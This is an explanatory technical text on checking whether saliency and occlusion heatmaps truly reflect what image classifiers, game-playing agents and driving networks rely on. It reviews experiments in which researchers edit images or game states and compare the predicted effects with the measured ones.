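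In one experiment, pictures of digits had a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added to them. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second. In another experiment, each image combined two photographs, one from each of two groups of five classes, and a network learned to classify the photograph from the first group. The maps highlighted both photographs before this training and only the one from the first group afterwards, although the network's accuracy was only 77%.

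So guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the random-weight test may be too weak for choosing between methods. Their evidence is mainly example maps from two gradient methods, so it doesn't show how often occlusion maps would pass. The design still suits pixel-flipping well, because the images and architecture can stay the same while the relevant region changes.

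For the rover, the experimenter could swap the top and bottom halves of every frame and retrain each network. If a bright area moves with the wall, the content is probably responsible. If it stays at the bottom of the frame, the reading order or another fixed feature of the architecture is more likely responsible. The swap creates a new edge across the middle, so the map may also show a bright line there.

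Shifting the input image slightly can reveal grid patterns in the map without retraining the network. Shifting it one pixel to the right moves the wall but not the points at which AlexNet applies its filters, so a pattern that stays in place comes from the filters or the border. Shifts of up to 30 pixels should produce images fairly similar to those the rover's networks were trained on, because training used random cropping. Larger shifts may change the correct action as well as the map.

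### Agents that choose which patches to use

The architecture can also force an agent to use only a small part of the image. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) divides a 96 × 96 pixel game screen into 529 overlapping patches. In an attention layer, each patch distributes a total weight of 1 among all the patches, and the agent keeps the ten that receive the most weight. A small recurrent controller then receives the positions of those ten patches, but not their contents.

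In a car-racing game, the agent mostly selected patches along the borders of the road and shifted to the bends before turning. It scored 914 on average, and a score of 900 counts as solving the game. But its ten 7 × 7 patches can cover at most 5.3% of the screen, so its selection would be concentrated even if it had learned nothing.

The selected patches can still be important because the controller gets no other information about the current frame. Unselected patches also influence the steering indirectly through their votes. Changing a piece of grass has no effect if the same ten patches are selected in the same order, but a bright dot may cause the grass to be selected and alter the steering. An occlusion map of the screen would therefore combine the effects of the selected positions with those of the vote.

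Tests with altered pictures support the claim that the agent used the road. It scored 898 when a blob appeared in the background and 900 when bars covered the sides of the screen, so it didn't need those parts of the picture to stay the same. When Tang's group added a false lane beside the real one, the agent selected the false lane and drove onto it. The false-lane test is stronger evidence, because when the agent's selection changed, its driving changed to match.

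The selected patches are harder to interpret in a third case, where the group replaced the grass with random noise and trained a new agent. The agent selected only noise, never the road, but still averaged 577 points. It appeared to steer away from the selected positions, treating the gap between them as the road. The average rose to 660 with 20 patches and fell to 452 with five, although scores varied widely. A map of the selected patches would correctly show what reached the controller, but someone could easily conclude from it that the agent had failed to detect the road.

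An experimenter could test whether the original agent uses the road border by moving a section of the border and checking whether the selected patches and the steering follow. For the agent trained on noise, the experimenter could put a strip of noise across part of the road. If the selected patches move onto the strip and the car steers around it, the agent is using the position of the noise. Replacing the coordinates of one selected patch at a time would show which of the ten positions affect the action.

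### Agents with built-in attention

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, use a softer form of selection. Their agent for Atari games turns each screen into a grid of 27 × 20 cells. At every step, a recurrent controller sends out four queries. For each query, the attention layer gives every cell a weight $A_{ij}$ and returns the weighted average of the cells' values:

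$$a_c = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} V_{ijc}$$

Here $V_{ijc}$ is the value of feature $c$ in cell $(i,j)$. The controller receives only these averages, so a cell with almost no weight contributes almost nothing directly. In four games, Mott's group set every weight below 10% of the highest to zero and rescaled the others. The agents played about as well as before, so they didn't need the low-weight cells.

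A high attention weight on a cell doesn't mean the information came from the pixels at that location. Before the attention layer, a convolutional LSTM combines information from neighbouring cells and carries it from frame to frame. With the layer sizes that Mott's group list, a cell can draw on an area 36 pixels wide in the current frame, and the width grows by 16 pixels for each earlier frame. Eight frames back, the area is 164 pixels wide, which is wider than the screen. Information from one side of the screen could therefore end up in a cell on the other.

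Tests that alter the pixels are more informative. In Seaquest, the group added a fish at an unexpected time and place. The agent attended to it, moved towards it and fired, then turned back and fired again when the fish did not disappear. The group also applied the blurring test of Greydanus and colleagues to a frame from Ms. Pac-Man, and the resulting map corresponded well with the attention weights.

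They also blurred the screen of an agent without the attention layer. Both agents chose actions based mostly on the area around Pac-Man, though the map of the agent with attention was sharper. This similarity suggests that the attention layer didn't cause the focus on that area. But for expected points, the ordinary agent's map highlighted the score display, while the map of the agent with attention highlighted possible paths ahead. The architecture may have changed what the agent learned to use, in which case the maps reflect a real difference between the agents.

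Mott and colleagues tested whether the agent could do without the cells it weighted least. An experimenter could test whether it uses the cells it weights most by replacing their values with values from another frame and comparing the effect with that of the same replacement in randomly chosen cells. Setting the highest weights to zero instead would shift all the weight to other cells, which could by itself disrupt the agent's behavior. Because the agent has a memory, the experimenter should also blur the corresponding pixels over several consecutive frames. If these changes alter the action in a way that fits the altered content, and equal changes elsewhere do not, the agent is using the region it selected.

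## Checking maps against known causes and behaviour

A heatmap is more useful if it lets us predict what a network will do when something in the scene changes. These predictions are easiest to check in artificial tasks, where the experimenter controls what information the network can use.

### Planted cues and removable parts

An experimenter can create a known answer by planting a cue, as Greydanus's group did with hint pixels in Atari games. But the answer is known only if the network uses the cue. Suppose someone trains a rover with a red card on the wall before every left-hand bend. If the bend is also visible, the network may not use the card, and a map that leaves the card dark would then be correct. Before using the card to judge maps, the experimenter has to remove it and check that the rover drives worse.

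Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, went further and controlled everything in the picture. They used a computer to draw birds of 50 invented species. All the birds share the same plain body, and only the combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail identifies the species. The background objects, lighting and viewpoint vary at random. Without these five parts, a classifier could only guess, so the background doesn't reveal the species.

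The computer can redraw any bird without, say, its beak, leaving no hole or grey patch. Hesse's group also removed a random selection of the five parts, from none to all, in half of the training images. Every species that fitted the remaining parts counted as a correct answer. The networks therefore learned to handle missing parts, which deals with much of the problem with replacement values.

To test a heatmap, they add up its scores within each part and compare the ranking of the five parts with the ranking of the real effects. The real effect of a part is the drop in the correct species' logit when the part disappears. Their score is

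$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

where $\rho_n$ is the Spearman rank correlation for image $n$. A score of 0.5 therefore means no relation on average. Converting the published scores back to average correlations gives:

| Heatmap | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
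| Input × gradient | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Hesse and colleagues didn't test a plain occlusion map, and RISE is the nearest method in the table. It came first on the transformer and a close second on VGG16, but was barely better than chance on the ResNet-50. One possible reason is that the networks had learned to cope with missing parts, as in the test images, but not with the random dark areas that RISE puts over half the picture to make its maps.

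The group also checked whether each method had found enough of the right parts. In one test they kept only the parts that a map marked as important, and in another they removed only those parts. With RISE, the network's answer stayed the same in 71% to 75% of images in the first test and changed in 70% to 74% in the second. With LIME, the figures were 88% to 96% and 90% to 96%. Like RISE, LIME alters many regions in combination, so the weakness of RISE here doesn't extend to all such methods. Hesse's group suggest that coarse maps do badly because the parts are small. On the ResNet-50, RISE also marked as important 37% of the bird parts and background objects whose removal made almost no difference.

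But the ranking that serves as the correct answer is itself an occlusion map with five patches. An occlusion map made by removing exactly those parts would get a perfect score by definition, so the benchmark would not reveal the method's weaknesses. Redundancy is likely to be one of them. The parts allow 2,592 combinations, of which only 50 are species. If the species are a random selection, the four parts left after removing one would fit a second species only about 8% of the time. The confidence of a network that had learned the task perfectly would therefore usually stay high whichever part was missing, just as the rover can still detect a bend when one of the two walls is hidden. The order of the five drops may then depend on small differences that have little to do with the task.

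This may partly explain why every method ranked the parts poorly, even BagNet, a network that scores small patches separately and had the highest overall score in the study. Hesse's group suggest other reasons, that the methods may be unable to convey relative importance or that a map with one number per region may be too simple a description of the network.

### Turning a map into a testable claim

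A game-playing agent has no list of removable parts, and people who map its behaviour usually want to explain more than one output. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 of the papers, that relied on such a map as evidence. All 46 treated the bright regions as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three had further experimental evidence. One of the untested claims was that Greydanus's Pong agent exploited a predictable opponent.

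Two of the three tested claims came from Annasamy and Sycara (2019), who suspected their agents had memorised what to do. An agent relying on memory would make a specific mistake in each of their two altered games, and both agents did. When they added a pellet beside the route their Ms. Pac-Man agent usually took, the agent left it uneaten and carried on as before. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of enemies upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left, which no longer worked.

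Atrey's group wanted to make such tests routine. They first write each claim in a fixed form: certain objects are bright on the map, so the agent has learned to represent something about them, and this produces a certain behaviour. They then change the objects in the game and make new maps. Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games, lets them set the position of every object. Because the game draws the new frame, the picture has no blurred patches or stray dots.

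They distinguish three kinds of change. A distortion, such as most occlusion, alters pixels but not the state of the game. A semantics-preserving change alters the state but preserves the concept being tested, for example by moving a tunnel to another part of the wall. A "fat-hand" change also alters the concept, so its effect is hard to attribute.

The group trained agents with a convolutional network and tested three claims, using maps made by taking gradients, by Greydanus's blurring and by masking whole objects.

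In Breakout, the map was bright around a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey's group tested this by moving all the bricks sideways. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the bright area should have moved with the gap. Instead, it became weaker as the bricks moved left and stronger as they moved right. The ball and paddle were on the right, so the group also moved those to the far left, but the map's original pattern still didn't return.

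This is good evidence against a general habit of aiming at tunnels, but not evidence that the original map was wrong. The agent may depend on the gap only when it is on the side where the agent normally digs. Each map would then be accurate for its own frame, and the mistake would be inferring a general concept from one frame. The test also compared only maps. Counting how often the ball went through the moved gap would have shown whether the agent aimed at it.

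In the game Amidar, the agent has to cover a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. The score display was often as bright on the map as the agent's own character, so perhaps the agent used the score to tell how far along its usual route it was. Atrey's group changed the display in four ways: they reset it to 0 every so often, replaced it with random numbers, held it constant, or made it count down from 3,000. They followed the agent for 1,000 steps, 50 times. The changes reduced the agent's rewards to different degrees, typically because it died early, but the score's brightness on the map changed over time in almost the same way as in the normal game.

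Atrey and colleagues conclude that the map doesn't determine the behaviour. They report only weak correlations between changes in reward and changes in the display's brightness on the map, from 0.04 to 0.27 for the object-masking maps. (Their text describes all but one of these as insignificant, but their table shows that all but one are significant.) At most, brightness accounts for about 7.5% of the variation in reward. The map still correctly highlighted something the agent depended on, since changing only the display made the agent play worse, but it couldn't show what the agent used the number for.

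In Amidar, enemies seemed brighter in the maps when they were close, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby danger. But over 1,000 frames, the object-masking maps showed no consistent relation between brightness and distance. Moving the enemies nearer or farther away gave correlations between −0.07 and 0.04 for all five enemies.

In the blurring maps, which are closer to ordinary occlusion, nearer enemies were brighter during normal play, with correlations between distance and brightness of −0.19 to −0.32. When the group moved the enemies, only one of the five correlations was still distinguishable from zero, at −0.13. So the impression that nearby enemies stood out had some basis, but distance probably wasn't the main cause. In normal play, enemies tend to be close at particular moments and places, and one of those may have affected the brightness instead.

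The group advises using maps for exploration rather than explanation. The three cases support this, though they come from only two games and one type of agent. Two of the three also leave out the last step, checking whether the agent's behaviour fits the claim.

### Predicting how agents will behave

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do more to connect maps to behaviour. They add up each map's scores over whole objects, such as the ball or the bricks, and average the totals over a fixed set of frames, which gives each agent a profile they can follow throughout training. Their main maps come from LRP, but they repeat several of the central results with gradients and altered images.

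In Breakout, they trained ten agents with each of four learning algorithms, using the same network architecture. By the end, the bricks received about 60% of the total for two of the algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, but only about 20% for the other two, A2C and PPO. All except DQN reached similar scores in the game, so the scores alone would not have revealed this difference. If the profiles were right, changing the bricks should harm only the first two groups. Beylier's group changed the colour of the bricks and measured

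$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{altered}} - r_{\text{normal}}}{r_{\text{normal}}}$$

where $r$ is the average reward over ten games. The result for the DQN and QR-DQN agents fell towards −1, which means almost complete failure. For the A2C and PPO agents it stayed near 0. Changing the colour of the score display and a wall, which together covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of them.

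This is one of the more convincing tests of a map, because the agents played whole games, the control changed about as many pixels, and the maps predicted which agents would fail. The result shows that two groups of agents relied on the exact appearance of the bricks, a fragility similar to what flipping a pixel can reveal. But because the bricks changed colour and stayed in place, the test doesn't show that the agents used the arrangement of the bricks to decide where to aim.

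To test a preference in a second experiment, Beylier's group made versions of Pong with two balls that looked alike apart from their colour. In one version only the first ball earned points, and in another both did. The group gave 20 trained agents from each version 100 trials in which the agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents more often went for the ball with the larger share on their maps, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change this. Agents from the first version still sometimes went for the worthless ball, which also had a small share on their maps.

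The third experiment used a simulated human arm with 26 muscles, which had four seconds to press the button matching a colour on a screen. The agents received camera images and proprioception, the sense of where the joints are and what forces act on them. Proprioception had most of the weight in the profiles. Since the buttons never moved, Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised their positions and hardly needed to see them.

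They trained new agents with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres at random, and the buttons had a clearly larger share in these agents' profiles. This fits the suspicion but doesn't test the original agents, which never faced a moved button. It's also hard to tell what effect the larger share had, because the new agents mostly failed at the task, scoring −4.5 on average compared with 76.4 for the agents with fixed buttons. A direct test would be to move a button in front of one of the original agents. This would show whether the agent has memorised the old position and still reaches for it, or can see the button and follows it despite the button's smaller share in its profile.

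Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, compare agents with people in six Atari games. They train one network to predict the player's next action and a second to produce a map by selecting the parts of the frame that the first can use. The selection has to be small, and features from an unrelated frame replace the rest. The maps for human players were sparser than those for agents and agreed better with a model of where people had recently looked. New agents trained with the human maps as a guide did slightly better than agents trained without a guide.

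These maps describe a network that predicts the player's actions, and a feature of the screen can predict an action without causing it. If a car in a racing game is already drifting left, its angle may predict that the player will keep steering left, even if the player is watching the next bend. We can find out what causes an artificial agent's action by changing the frame and running the agent again, but recorded human games don't allow this. Krauss and Yairi also removed the score from the screen to stop the networks from relying on it, so their comparison can't reveal a dependence like the one in Amidar.

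### Moving the road in front of a driving network

For a steering network, the natural edit is to move something in the image and see whether the steering changes to match. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) did this in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* with PilotNet, NVIDIA's convolutional network. PilotNet takes a camera image and outputs $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius, so 0 means straight ahead.

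The maps come from filter outputs rather than occlusion. The method averages the outputs in each convolutional layer, enlarges the top layer's average to the size of the layer below, multiplies it by that layer's average, and repeats the process with the result down to the image. The bright areas included lane markings, parked cars and the grass at the roadside. These look like sensible things to steer by, but the method only finds places with strong filter outputs, and the later layers may not use some of them.

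Bojarski's group divided each image into two classes of pixels: the map's bright areas, widened by 30 pixels, and everything else. They shifted each class sideways while leaving the other in place, and also shifted the whole image for comparison. They recorded the median change in steering across 200 images for each size of shift. Shifting the bright areas changed the steering in proportion to the shift, by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting everything else had a much smaller effect.

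PilotNet's response grew steadily with the shift, which disruption alone would be unlikely to produce. Shifting the whole image also shows how large a response to expect. The shifted images were probably not very unfamiliar to the network, since its training included images that simulated a car away from the centre of its lane.

The comparison between the two classes is somewhat unfair because shifting a smooth stretch of road or sky hardly changes the picture, while shifting a lane marking changes it a lot. A map from an edge detector might therefore have passed the same test. The group could have checked for this by shifting other areas with equally strong edges, such as buildings or the horizontal line of a crosswalk, which their map left dark in one example. Because of the 30-pixel margin, the test also can't show that the map's fine detail was right.

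### When each action changes the next image

Bojarski's test used single images, as the driving study's pixel flips did. As Atrey and colleagues point out, an agent's actions can interact over a long time, while a classifier only has to label the image in front of it. A simple model shows how this can mislead us about driving. Let $y_t$ be the vehicle's distance from the centre of the track in frame $t$, and suppose that

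$$y_{t+1} = (1-k)\,y_t + b_t$$

Here $k$ is the share of the distance that the network corrects in each frame, and $b_t$ is a sideways push caused by an edit to the image. At the rover's thirty frames a second, some possible outcomes are:

| Push from the edit | Correction $k$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mm in one frame | 0.1 | 2 mm left after 22 frames |
| 1 mm in every frame | 0.1 | Settles 10 mm from the centre |
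| 1 mm in every frame | 0 | 300 mm from the centre after ten seconds |
| 1 mm in one frame | −0.1 | About 117 mm from the centre after 50 frames |

In a test on one frame, the first edit would score twenty times worse than the others, although its effect soon disappears. The outcome depends mostly on $k$, which describes how the network responds when the vehicle is already off course. Stored frames from good drivers contain few such moments, so PilotNet's training included off-centre images, each paired with the steering needed to return to the middle of the lane.

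A worse problem is that an edit may change $k$ itself. Suppose the rover uses the track wall only to correct its position. A centred frame needs no correction, so hiding the wall doesn't change the action, and an occlusion map of that frame shows the wall as irrelevant. But hiding the wall also reduces $k$ to 0, so the rover won't correct for the next small disturbance and may leave the track.

The remedy is to let the vehicle drive while the edit stays in place. A simulator can hide the same section of wall in every frame, and on a real track a strip of cloth can cover it. The experimenter should start some runs off-centre, repeat each run, and compare how far the vehicle strays and how often it hits a wall with and without the edit. Actions can be compared frame by frame only for the first few frames, because after that the two runs no longer contain the same images. As with single flips,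 the test needs a control, such as a strip of cloth of the same size on the floor.

### Edits that change the right answer

Removing information only shows that a network needs it. A stricter test changes the information so that a different answer becomes correct. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about pictures. Its benchmark has 687 pairs of images, and each pair shares a question. The images in a pair differ by a small edit that changes the correct answer, such as adding an object to be counted, changing a printed weight from 8 kg to 4 kg, or turning a mirror so that a laser beam lands elsewhere.

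They report two measures. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gets both images right. The collapse rate covers only the pairs in which the model gets at least one image right, and measures how often it gives the same answer to both. These are some of the results:

| Model | Pair accuracy | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6% | 5.8% |
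| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2% | 13.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 23.3% | 50.6% |

GPT-4o, from 2024, kept the same answer in about half of the pairs that counted. Most 2026 models did so much less often. Kimi K2.6 nearly always changed its answer and had the lowest collapse rate of the 24 models in the study, but it often changed to a wrong answer and got fewer than half of the pairs right.

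Unlike an occlusion map, the two measures distinguish sensitivity from correct use. Someone guessing at random among ten possible answers would have a collapse rate of 2/19, or about 11%, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.7's, but would get both images right in only 1% of pairs. A fragile model that changed its answer after any edit would also have a low collapse rate. Edits of the same size that leave the correct answer unchanged would reveal this fragility, because the model would change its answer after those too.

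Zhu and colleagues also showed some models the two images one after the other in the same conversation. Pair accuracy fell from 80.2% to 49.3% for Qwen3.6-Plus but barely changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 77.1% to 76.6%. The edited image was the same as before, so the earlier image and answer must have influenced Qwen3.6-Plus. Similarly, a driving network with a memory may respond differently to a hidden wall if the wall was visible a second earlier, so an occlusion test should include runs in which the wall is hidden from the start.

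### Editing objects and editing pixels

Editing an object tests an idea such as "the agent avoids enemies" and keeps the picture natural, but it usually changes several things at once. Moving the track wall in a simulator also moves its shadow and uncovers a piece of floor. If the rover then turns, any of these changes could be the reason. Editing pixels can change the shadow without moving the wall, but it produces a picture that the camera would never record.

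An image that the game would never produce can sometimes test a map better than a natural one. Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent with a built-in attention map to play Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface for oxygen. In one sequence, the map covered the oxygen gauge just as the submarine began to rise, and they concluded that the agent recognised it was low on oxygen. Lowering the oxygen in the game would be a poor test of this, because the gauge would fall too. A better test would be to redraw the gauge as full while the oxygen runs out, so that the two no longer match. If the submarine stays down and runs out of air, the agent was relying on the gauge.

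The two kinds of edit also work well together. Take a frame $x$ with the wall in its normal place and a frame $x'$ with the wall moved, and suppose that the move changes the rover's action. Then copy one region $r$ from $x$ into $x'$ and calculate how much of the original output returns:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{f(x'_{r \leftarrow x}) - f(x')}{f(x) - f(x')}$$

Suppose $f$, the logit for "forward" minus the logit for "left", is 3 in the original frame and −1 after the wall moves. If copying back the foot of the wall from the original frame raises $f$ to 2, that region restores 75% of the difference. If copying back an equally large piece of floor raises $f$ only to −0.8, the floor restores 5%. Moving the wall shows that its position matters, and copying pixels back shows which part of the image gives the network most of that information.

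The pasted region comes from a real frame, so there is no need for an artificial fill such as a black square or a blur. The paste can still leave a visible seam, and it can create a scene the rover has never encountered, with half a wall in each of two places. The effect of the seam can be estimated by copying the same region from another frame in which the wall is also in the moved position. This would produce a similar seam without restoring the old information.
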